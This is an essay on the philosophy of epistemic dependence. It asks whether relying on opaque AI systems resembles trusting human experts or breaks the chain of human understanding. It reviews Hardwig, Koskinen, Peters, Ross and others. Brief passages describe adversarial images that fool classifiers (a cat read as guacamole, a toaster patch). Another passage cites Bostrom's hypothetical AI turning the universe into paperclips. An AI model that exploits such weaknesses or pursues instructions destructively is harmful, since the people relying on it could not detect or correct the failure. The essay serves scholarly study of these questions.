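# Is Relying on AI We Cannot Understand a Real Loss, or Ordinary Reliance on Experts?

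## How people rely on what they do not understand

Epistemic dependence is reliance on someone or something else for a belief whose grounds one cannot check oneself. It is common. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis, and travelers board aircraft they could not repair. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that no human can fully explain is another case of it or a new kind of loss. The German sociologist Max Weber gave a classic description of the ordinary case in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), first given as a lecture in Munich in 1917. Unless he is a physicist, Weber said, a streetcar passenger has no idea how the car got into motion, and he does not need to know. He counts on the car to behave as it usually does and plans accordingly.

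Weber denied that science and technology had given people more knowledge of the conditions they live under. Someone who makes and uses simple tools knows far more about them than a passenger knows about a streetcar. He thought modern people are instead confident that "if one but wished one could learn" how things work. They assume that no mysterious forces are at work, so they don't need magic. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world.

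The passenger believes that somebody knows how the streetcar works and that he could learn it himself. Either belief can be false, and much of the later dispute over AI is about which of them a person needs. Weber's second example, money, casts doubt on the first belief. He bet that if there were economists in the hall, almost every one would explain differently how money can buy things, sometimes more and sometimes less.

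### The layman and the expert

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his carburetor needed rebuilding, that slums cause emotional disorders. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but thought life was too short to do it for all of them.

Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, and a layman, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim, for instance because B knows that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig held that this is enough to make B's belief rational, even if B could never do the research, judge its quality or understand how it supports the conclusion. He thought it absurd to say that only people who hold the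 evidence believe rationally, because that would mean people become less rational as their culture learns more.

Hardwig allowed that B may rely on C's word that A is competent, but he required the chain of such appeals, however long, to end with a person who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a truth by citing authorities. He also concluded that a rational layman should usually not make up his own mind on matters where experts exist, a conclusion many readers dislike. The layman may raise objections but has to let the expert judge whether they are good. The exceptions concern the expert's character and situation, as when the layman has grounds to think that the expert is lying or protecting colleagues. Hardwig mostly set aside the question of how a layman should choose among experts who disagree.

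Hardwig said that the reasons B, the layman, has are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and counts B's good reasons as evidence for the claim. Hardwig had foreseen the objection and thought it made little difference, because B's reasons depend on A's whether or not we call them evidence.

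Hardwig admitted that he had struggled with freshman calculus and failed, and he suspected that he would never possess the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried. He could still believe that somebody knows. His admission is more awkward for Weber's passenger, because it means that the belief that one could learn it if one wished is false for many people and many subjects, and was false long before AI.

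Hardwig's best-known example also challenges that belief. It is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that showed charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimentalists could have built the apparatus.

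Hardwig reduced the case to a chain of five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C accepts A's fact on A's word and draws a conclusion from it. D combines that conclusion with B's fact to infer the final result, which E accepts from D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig offered two answers to the question of whether anyone knows the result, and left the choice to his readers. D and E may know it "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or the community of five may know it, although no member does. If the second answer is right, the passenger's belief that somebody knows is true only of a group.

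### The division of cognitive labor

Philosophers call this arrangement the division of cognitive labor. Different people know different things and rely on one another for the rest. Hilary Putnam described a version of it for language in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Most people who use the word "gold" cannot tell gold from a good imitation, but their word still refers to gold because some members of the community can run the tests and the others defer to them. Philip Kitcher, in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival methods. If every chemist working on the structure of a molecule chooses the most promising method, the community has nothing to fall back on when that method fails, so it often does better with a few people on a less promising one. Kitcher used a simple model to show that scientists who compete for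 credit may spread out this way without anyone directing them, because each scientist using a crowded method has only a small chance of getting the credit.

Such arrangements differ in whether anyone can survey the whole. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Eric Schliesser cites Adam Smith's 1776 remark that the number of people whose work supplies a common laborer's needs "exceeds all computation". Schliesser compares this with the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organized during the French Revolution. Human computers did the arithmetic, and each had to understand only a single step. The mathematician in charge could, in principle, check every step, but no one could do that for Smith's economy.

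### Knowing, understanding and checking

People often use "understanding" to mean knowing that a claim is true, understanding why it is true, or being able to check it, and each of these can occur without the others. If Hardwig's idea of vicarious knowledge is right, he could know on a physicist's authority that a quark is a fundamental particle without having any idea what a quark is. He thought he might follow studies of how the mass media affect voters, but he could not assess their methods, so he would have had some understanding without the ability to check. People also commonly check claims without understanding why they are true. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 97 times 89 is 8,633 without learning how to find the factors of a large number.

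Understanding something, as distinct from knowing it, means grasping how and why it works well enough to explain it, predict it and find what went wrong. A streetcar passenger knows that the streetcar runs, and roughly checks this every morning by riding it, but needs a mechanic when it stops between stations. A larger example from science is AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Florian Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* notes that there are now more than 200 million structures from AI, alongside roughly 300,000 from experiments. But the question of why a protein folds as it does remains. A laboratory can test one of these predictions, so a biologist may know a protein's shape, and have checked it, without being able to explain why it folds that way.

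### Reliance and trust

The passenger relies on the streetcar, in the sense that he counts on it to work, but he may or may not trust it. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will and so becoming vulnerable to its limits. Kant's neighbors, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Reliance can also outlast trust. In Baier's example, a customer goes on buying food at the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, because there is nowhere else to buy it.

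Later philosophers often shortened this to the rule that only trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on how others have read Baier, points out that she allowed for a milder case, in which the trusted person merely lets us down, but this does not change the distinction between trust and reliance. In the strong sense, trust is an attitude toward an agent who can betray us and whom we can hold responsible. A passenger hurt in a crash can reasonably resent a company that skipped its inspections, but it would make no sense to resent the brakes. Many philosophers of science hold that researchers who cannot recheck one another's work need this kind of trust. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) finds that requirement hard to reconcile with the use of opaque AI.

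### Degrees of opacity

Paul Humphreys (2009) gave the word "opaque" its fairly exact meaning in this literature in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of this. For example, a streetcar is opaque to most of its passengers but essentially opaque to few, if any.

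Humphreys applied the stronger term to computer simulations, arguing that their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He dated the change to the 1940s, when scientists first relied on electronic computers to get from theory to application. He acknowledged a parallel with large research teams, in which no one person understands the whole process, but held that the opacity of computation has very different sources. One possible difference is that a physicist in a team like Hardwig's who questions a number can look for the colleague who produced it, whereas no colleague carried out the steps of a simulation. Humphreys' case does rest on practical limits, though. A patient person could do any single step by hand, but could not follow the whole computation because of the number of steps and the way they combine.

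Boge and Paul Grünke added a level of opacity in *Computer simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon* (2019). They call a process *fundamentally* opaque if no agent of any nature could ever know all the relevant elements. Their test case is the demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an intelligence that could calculate the entire future of the universe. The software that simulates particle collisions for ATLAS, an experiment at CERN, near Geneva, has about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million after translation into machine instructions. Presumably no human will ever review all of it, but the demon could, because the program fixes what happens at every step. Boge and Grünke say the same of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, so they consider both opaque only relative to human limits. To find even a candidate for fundamental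 opacity, they turned to Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

In their logical notation, the levels of opacity differ only in scope. Ordinary opacity requires that there is something relevant this agent does not know now. Essential opacity requires this to hold at all times, and fundamental opacity requires it to hold at all times and for all agents. Read literally, their formula for essential opacity is too loose, because it replaces "cannot know" with "never knows". It would cover a passenger who could easily have learned about electric motors but never did. Boge's later summary restores the "cannot". He adds that all of the levels can occur without AI, and that even the makers of measuring instruments only partly know how their products work in detail.

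If a process is essentially opaque to every human being, nobody has the full account of it and the passenger could not acquire one, so both of his beliefs are false of that process. If the process were fundamentally opaque, the only further difference would be that no other kind of mind could follow it either.

### How much people think they understand

Weber's passenger realizes that he does not know how the streetcar moves, but the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people often overrate their grasp of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the way 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations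 for four of the items, then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. At the end they rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of movies, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people overrate all their knowledge about equally. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

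The cause of this drop is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker "works" usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. At least some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so its size is a poor measure of how little a person knows about the thing they explained.

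A 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, proposes that the illusion may also arise because people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, the passenger who believes he could find out at any time can come to believe, without noticing, that he already knows.

People who depend on an AI system that no human can fully explain may be like the streetcar passenger, relying as people always have on knowledge they don't have themselves. Or they may have lost something the passenger had, because no one understands the system and no one could learn to.

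## The case that this is ordinary division of labor

According to the continuity view, dependence on opaque AI is ordinary epistemic dependence and raises no new problem of principle. Its defenders can accept that some AI is essentially opaque to every human being, and argue that the streetcar passenger never needed anyone to understand the whole process. There are four main independent arguments for this view, the oldest of which comes from writers who were not thinking about AI.

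### The gain from not having to think

Arabic numerals let ordinary people do arithmetic that once took great skill. Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician and philosopher, wrote in *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that before their introduction, multiplication was difficult and dividing whole numbers took the highest mathematical ability. He thought hardly anything in the modern world would have astonished an ancient Greek mathematician more than learning that much of Western Europe could divide the largest numbers.

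A good notation lets people take steps of reasoning almost mechanically, by eye, and keep their attention for harder problems. Whitehead wrote that civilization advances as people add to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them", and he rejected the common advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He compared thinking to cavalry charges in a battle, which are few, need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments.

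People sometimes use a symbol before anyone understands it. Whitehead thought it very likely that the people who introduced the symbol 0 had no definite idea of a number zero. They wanted a mark for an empty place, as in 50, and the idea probably developed later, from the use of the mark.

Still, a pupil who divides by rote relies on a method that mathematicians can justify, and the pupil could learn the justification. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a case in which nobody has the full account. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in scattered pieces, and that no single mind could ever hold it all. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty.

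Hayek used tin as an example. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Its users do not need to know the cause. They only need to know that they should use less, which they can tell from the price. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Perhaps only a handful of people know the original cause, but tens of thousands change what they do. Hayek applied Whitehead's remark about civilization to social life in general, where people constantly use rules and symbols they do not understand and so benefit from knowledge they do not have. He said that people had stumbled upon the price system without designing it, and had still not learned to make the best use of it.

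If Hayek is right, neither of the passenger's beliefs holds for prices. Nobody knows everything that goes into the price of tin, and nobody could learn it, yet a manufacturer who buys less tin when the price rises is acting sensibly. This is a good reason to doubt that sensible reliance always requires someone who understands the whole system.

It is less clear how much of the argument carries over to AI. The knowledge behind a price belongs to people who each understand a small part of it, while no person carried out the intermediate steps of an opaque computation. Hayek also wanted to leave decisions with the people on the spot, because they know things that a central authority cannot, so his argument fits poorly with handing a great many decisions to one system. Both he and Whitehead were describing practices that had worked. A bad rule saves as much thought as a good one, so people cannot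 choose which systems to rely on by how much thought they save.

### Human minds are opaque too

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objected that the people who now make such decisions could not meet that standard either.

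People can usually give reasons for a decision, but giving reasons is different from revealing the mental process that produced it. People often mistake their own motives and construct plausible reasons afterwards. One researcher quoted by Zerilli and colleagues thinks that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds, so that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. Judges must give reasons in public, but a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Even a judge who states how much weight each factor had in sentencing cannot show how the brain arrived at those weights.

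Zerilli and his colleagues still supported a legal right to an explanation of AI decisions, but they disagreed with the Lords about what it should contain. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining behavior by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance. Saying that Mary stays home on Saturday night because she is saving to buy a house is a good explanation, and a catalog of her brain states would only get in the way. Zerilli and his colleagues wanted similar explanations of machines' decisions. For a car insurer's model, the explanation might be that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

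They also considered the objection that committees, unlike machines, force their members to justify themselves to one another. They answered with a 1978 experiment in which people tried to jump the line at a photocopier. Those who gave a reason succeeded more often, even when the reason was only that they had to make copies. They admitted that a photocopier line is very different from a parole board, but the experiment suggests that people may accept a justification without looking at its quality.

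People may ask more of machines because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have suggested (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). If so, the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil found with zippers and can openers also applies to other people's minds.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defended the double standard. Their main example was the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software depended heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In the language of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation is of little use to someone trying to prevent the next crash,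 who needs to know that the design relied on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argued that because people can change an algorithm's design much more easily than they can rewire a brain, they are more responsible for what the algorithm does and should hold it to a higher standard.

They also argued that for some systems no explanation in terms of beliefs is available. They imagined a neural network that recognizes dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each giving the color of a pixel. One of the features that decides the matter might be

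x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is one of the inputs. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this expression. Another program may offer an approximate explanation in plain words, but if nobody can interpret the original feature, nobody can check that the approximation is faithful to it. Günther and Kasirzadeh called such systems "proper black boxes" and thought that people would have to explain them at the level of design.

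The Boeing case is a good argument that understanding a design helps people find faults. But engineers wrote that software and could trace the fault to a particular choice. A trained network may have no comparable choice to find, and a design-level account of the dog recognizer would consist of expressions like the one above. So Günther and Kasirzadeh have a better case for wanting more from machines than for thinking that people can always get it.

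Both sides agree that nobody can inspect the process behind a human decision. Hidden workings alone therefore do not make it irrational to rely on AI, though AI and people may not be equally safe to rely on.

### Answering for a system without seeing into it

Koskinen argues that science requires trust between people who can take responsibility for their tools, and that nobody can take full responsibility for a tool that is opaque to everyone. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replied that this depends on what taking responsibility means. He distinguished two notions:

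- *Full insight.* To take responsibility for a system, a person must fully understand how it works internally, including everything relevant in the computations that lead to its outputs.
- *Control.* The person must be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Peters thought that Koskinen's argument requires full insight, that this is far too much to ask, and that control is enough. If he is right, the developers of an opaque system can answer for it, and the scientists who use it have someone to trust. He also worried that requiring full insight would let companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody can be fully responsible for a system that nobody fully understands.

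Peters's first example was a three-year-old boy, whose brain, he said, is more opaque than any existing AI. The boy's parents often cannot tell why he does what he does, but if he damages someone's property, they commonly have to pay. People do not hold small children morally responsible for their actions and instead hold the parents responsible. So a person can take responsibility for something without understanding how it works inside.

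The example shows that people can be liable for what they do not understand, although some legal systems make parents pay only if they supervised the child carelessly. It is much less clear that the example applies to science. Koskinen replied that moral and legal responsibility do not generally require the informed epistemic responsibility that scientists need from one another. Peters quotes her reply in *Living with Uncertainty*, his second contribution to the exchange. She readily accepted that developers are morally responsible for tools whose workings they cannot vouch for.

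Her distinction seems right. Suppose the boy says he saw a fox in the garden. His parents would have to pay for a window he broke, but that liability gives a neighbor no reason to believe him about the fox. The neighbor might reasonably believe him if his parents said that he knows foxes from dogs and doesn't make things up. They could vouch for him this way without knowing anything about his brain, because they have watched him for three years. The child example therefore helps Peters only if developers know their systems in a similar way. One difference between the cases favors Peters, since developers choose the training data, the training method and the tests, whereas parents do not choose how a child's mind works.

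Peters relied on these choices in his answer to Koskinen. Developers can measure how much each input influences a model's results, remove or change the inputs that have little or no effect, then retrain the model and test it again. He argued that this makes them responsible for the model's results as knowledge, and not only for the harm it does. Some uncertainty would remain, as it always does in empirical science.

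Peters's other argument is stronger. Koskinen had written that no accountable agent could fully grasp how an opaque instrument works and so take full responsibility for it. Peters replaced "instrument" with "individual researcher". The sentence is still true, because nobody fully grasps how a researcher's mind works, including the researcher. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for any scientist's conclusions, even in science done without AI.

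Koskinen answered that scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, whatever goes on in their own heads. Peters responded with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques in a particular region, says she trained on thousands of scans, and notes that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. These are good public reasons, though none describes what happens in her brain. Peters argued that software can supply similar reasons for an opaque model by marking the parts of the image that mattered most and reporting how the model was trained and how accurate it is.

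When the neuroradiologist points to the plaques, a colleague can ask whether plaques of that kind support the diagnosis, but when software highlights a region, the colleague must also ask whether the model really used that region. Peters recognized this and listed ways to check. For example, developers can mask the highlighted region and see whether the model does worse, or compare the results of several explanation methods. He said no single method is foolproof, but several together can give good grounds for confidence.

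Replacing "instrument" with "researcher" defeats the demand for full insight, since no human being could meet it. The substitution doesn't settle whether developers have control, which depends on the particular system. Peters includes reliability in his definition of control, so a company that could not show that its model was reliable would not have taken responsibility for it in his sense, however closely it watched the model.

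### Experts as the right comparison

Zerilli and colleagues compared AI with human decision-makers in general. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks trained specialists are a better comparison. People expect someone who makes an ordinary decision to explain it in terms most others can understand. They do not expect this of a structural engineer or an epidemiologist, because they would need similar training to follow the reasoning fully. Most people who leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane could not evaluate the forecast, but Ross holds that they act reasonably and ethically, even though a great deal is at stake.

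On this account, transparency is mostly a way to find out whether something is trustworthy. Patients trust a doctor because they believe that medical schools, boards and licensing authorities would not let an incompetent person practice. Ross argues that if institutions could show in a comparable way that an AI system is trustworthy, its users would not need an explanation.

This permission has fairly strict conditions, which Ross adapts from Hardwig's account of when a layman should defer to an expert. Neither humans nor transparent models should already have done the task on the scale intended for the opaque model. Transparent models must be unable to do it in practice. People must also be unable to explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available; being unwilling to pay for an explanation is not enough. Ross expects these conditions to rule out opaque AI in many of the most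 notorious cases where people already use it.

When a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross asks whether a transparent process could do the job equally well, considering fairness as well as speed and accuracy. If not, the benefits of success must still outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. The second harm is easy to overlook, but a ban on opaque models in medicine or food production might do more harm than the models' mistakes, and vulnerable people might suffer most of it.

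Ross also asks for several safeguards:

- *Credentials.* Organizations should certify opaque models for particular uses. Professional bodies can disbar a lawyer or take away a doctor's license, and Ross looks to them as a guide.
- *Independent models that agree.* Developers should build several models with different architectures, train them on different data, and see whether they reach the same decision. Ross thinks there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy.
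- *People in the process.* Humans should make the value judgments, weigh costs and benefits that have no common measure, and watch for biased results.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because human experts are much less opaque to one another than to laypeople. The organizations that certify doctors consist largely of people with medical training, who can question a candidate's reasoning. If a model is essentially opaque to everyone, its examiners are laypeople too, able to test its answers but not to assess its grounds for them. Hardwig required a chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence, whereas a chain based on Ross's credentials would end with people who have only test results.

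Ross relies partly on agreement among models in place of the missing examiner. Agreement is good evidence when the models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two models with different architectures can still make the same mistake if their data have the same bias, so Ross wants the data to differ as well. In 2022 Ross was unsure whether enough different models existed for any important task.

### What defenders of the view concede, and what would count against it

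Ross's largest concession is that opaque AI, as of 2022, had only a short and checkered history. People trust credentialing bodies because those bodies have long helped society build knowledge. Ross tentatively suggested counting a network's training epochs, or complete passes through its training data, as a substitute for years of experience. This does not seem to work. A profession earns trust over the years because its members meet new cases and other people see the results. Another pass through the same data adds no new cases and gives other people no results to judge.

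Peters conceded that the outside checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on human scientists. He thought developers, companies and scientists still had to agree on how to document design choices, test performance and audit models. He later suggested that trust comes in degrees, and that research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than research done by humans alone.

Zerilli and colleagues accepted that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people. Regulators would then have reason to get the best out of it, even if no human could meet the same standard. Oddly, this means the argument from parity weakens as AI improves, because AI's defenders can rely less on the comparison with human failings.

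All of them could make these concessions and still hold that AI raises no new problem of principle. Since they already allow that nobody may understand a system, evidence against their view would have to show that the proposed substitutes for understanding fail. Peters's position would be hard to defend if developers regularly could not predict or correct what their models do, or if the features that explanation software highlights had little to do with the results. Ross's would be hard to defend if separately trained models tended to agree on the same wrong answers.

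Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable, because AI may fail in less predictable ways. Human minds developed slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way, so their hidden processes are fairly predictable and will not produce certain decisions. In an extreme example that Hill takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. A more everyday worry is that an opaque system might discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before and that are harder to detect than familiar human racism.

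Hill also accepts that there might be no reason to treat opaque AI differently from people if there were only one kind, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. Likewise, he thinks nobody should entrust decisions to new kinds of humans if they were as varied and fast-changing as AI, and possibly as indifferent to human concerns. His argument rests mainly on possible failures rather than recorded ones, so it identifies what to look for without settling the matter. A long record of AI errors that resembled human errors would favor the continuity view, and frequent errors of a kind that no competent person makes would count against it.

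This kind of evidence would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must be able to vouch for the grounds for a result, no matter how reliable the system that produced it.

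## The case that AI breaks the chain of human understanding

According to the discontinuity view, AI differs in kind from earlier things people relied on, because there may be no accountable human who understands it. The streetcar passenger could not explain the streetcar, but a mechanic could, and the passenger's confidence rested on the understanding of people like the mechanic. Defenders of the view think confidence in an opaque AI system does not rest on anyone's understanding.

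### Answers without explanations

Two essays brought this worry to general readers. In one, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger worried that AI might do things nobody intended, change how people think and what they value, and do what people wanted without being able to explain why its methods were best. Kissinger thought the lack of explanations raised the most important question. Civilizations had always found ways to explain the world, he wrote, through religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. He asked what would become of societies that could no longer interpret their world in terms that meant something to them.

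But many of those explanations were false. Kissinger seems to have feared losing a shared account that makes sense to people, which is different from a correct understanding of how things work. A society might keep such an account no matter how opaque its machines became.

In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2019) wrote that people take on intellectual debt when they accept an answer first and leave the explanation for later. Drug discovery has long worked this way. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, listed its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because no one knew how it worked. But machine learning extends the practice from medicine to almost every field, and nobody knows how a trained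 model gets its answers.

Zittrain's most concrete worry was that AI can fail in unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image recognition software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. He also worried that AI systems would interact in ways nobody foresaw, and that companies satisfied with answers would draw research away from theory. He proposed a public balance sheet of intellectual debt, so that researchers could see where society relies on unexplained answers and work on the most dangerous ones first.

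His aspirin example counts against the claim that relying on AI differs in kind from earlier reliance on things nobody understood. People took aspirin for almost a century before anyone could explain how it worked. Anyone who thinks AI is a real break with the past has to identify something that people had before and now lack.

### Who answers for an instrument

Koskinen's candidate is a person who understands the instrument and answers for it. Her argument starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she thinks most philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together accept. The argument has four steps:

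1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, often because they lack the expertise. They therefore have to trust one another in the strong sense, and this kind of trust makes sense only toward agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
2. A scientist may use an instrument without understanding it, as long as someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
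3. Some AI systems are essentially opaque to all human beings, including their developers, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.
4. A scientist who uses such a system depends on something that is not an agent and has no accountable person behind it. The chain of trust ends in something that people can rely on but cannot trust.

Koskinen compares relying on an instrument to crossing a bridge, where people trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. She pieced this account together herself because most defenders of the necessary trust view have written little about instruments.

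Koskinen gives two reasons why science needs trust as well as reliability. First, colleagues can cheat or be reckless, and their reviewers can be dishonest too. Second, scientists make value judgments throughout their research. For example, a researcher who sorts tissue samples has to decide what to do with the doubtful ones, and a rule that misses fewer cancers will raise more false alarms. Her colleagues have to trust that she struck an acceptable balance. If a trained model sorts the samples, the balance may be one that no person chose.

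Koskinen limits her claim to the justification of results. She sees no problem if an AI system suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it without using opaque AI. She doesn't tell scientists to stop using these systems. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory theory that fits both the practice and the need for trust.

Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that the theory is at fault. Ortmann takes AlphaFold2 to show that people can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust. But AlphaFold2 is a favorable example because laboratories can test its predictions. A model that has sorted a million images into categories is harder to check when there is no independent record of the right answers.

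Koskinen also faces Peters's objection that human minds are opaque too. In a 2024 rejoinder, which Peters quotes, she asked that someone be able to describe the basis of a classification on request and explain the criteria for individual cases. This requires less than fully understanding the process, and people can often do it, as Peters's neuroradiologist did by pointing to the plaques. Koskinen's argument is better in this form, but it now depends partly on whether developers can reliably state the criteria a model uses. If they could, they could answer for the model in the way she asks.

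### Two attempts to repair the chain

Koskinen considers whether philosophers could fit opaque AI into the chain by changing their idea of an agent, for example by counting the AI system itself as one. The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a large system of people and machines that together produce knowledge. He still counted only the people as agents, since it makes no sense to praise or blame a mirror. In such a system, somebody has the job of checking that each piece of equipment works properly, but nobody can fully do this job for an essentially opaque image classifier. Koskinen says that the classifier then becomes a "quasi-agent". Scientists depend on it as they once depended only on colleagues, but it cannot answer for its work, so this option describes the gap in the chain but does not close it.

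The other possibility is to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, much as some philosophers treat a person and a notebook as a single mind, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow extended agents only if the human can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen thinks users of opaque AI do not meet this condition. A scientist would notice if a classifier labeled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a less obvious mistake that did just as much harm. The toaster example comes from an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2018), who designed a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of colors but makes image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the photograph.

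Andy Clark rejects the demand for monitoring. People do not monitor their own memories as they use them, he argues, so if a tool has really become part of someone's mind, there is no reason to monitor the tool. Koskinen has several objections to using Clark's idea for opaque AI:

- Clark and David Chalmers count a tool as part of a mind only if its user accepts what it delivers more or less automatically. Scientists test the results of opaque AI instead of simply accepting them.
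- Someone who has grown used to an ordinary instrument can still stop and explain it, or find the developer who can. A user of essentially opaque AI has no such person to turn to.
- Scientists do not accept hidden mental processes as justification. A historian may remember an event vividly, but other historians will want more than the memory. When a claim comes out of an opaque model, there may be no independent justification to offer, only an approximate analysis of what the model did.

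The objection about automatic acceptance is weak, because it implies that a careless scientist who stopped testing the results would have a better claim to form an extended agent with the machine than a careful one. The point about justification is stronger. It explains why scientists can tolerate not knowing how their colleagues' minds work, but still need to be able to examine the grounds for their conclusions. Even so, Koskinen does not rule out extended agents, and says only that without much further work they are not a firm basis for a theory of AI-based science.

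### A loss even if AI does better science

Koskinen asks whether scientists are entitled to rely on opaque AI. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and still find a loss. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. If it supplied a vaccine that worked, they think people should use it. But in a world that depended on the oracle, nobody could say why the vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

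For Heidari and Mohseni, an indispensable aim of science is "durable collective human understanding". They define it as the shared grasp that a community of human inquirers has of how and why the world works. The members hold different parts of it and pass it on to new members, and it shows in their ability to explain, predict and contest claims about the world. The definition has three dimensions:

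- *Comprehension.* People can explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations of the research.
- *Critical assessment.* They can challenge and evaluate claims, and reject them when necessary.
- *Capability retention.* The community keeps the skills it needs and does not become wholly dependent on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni think people can often still understand an AI result, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to weaken their skills and critical assessment.

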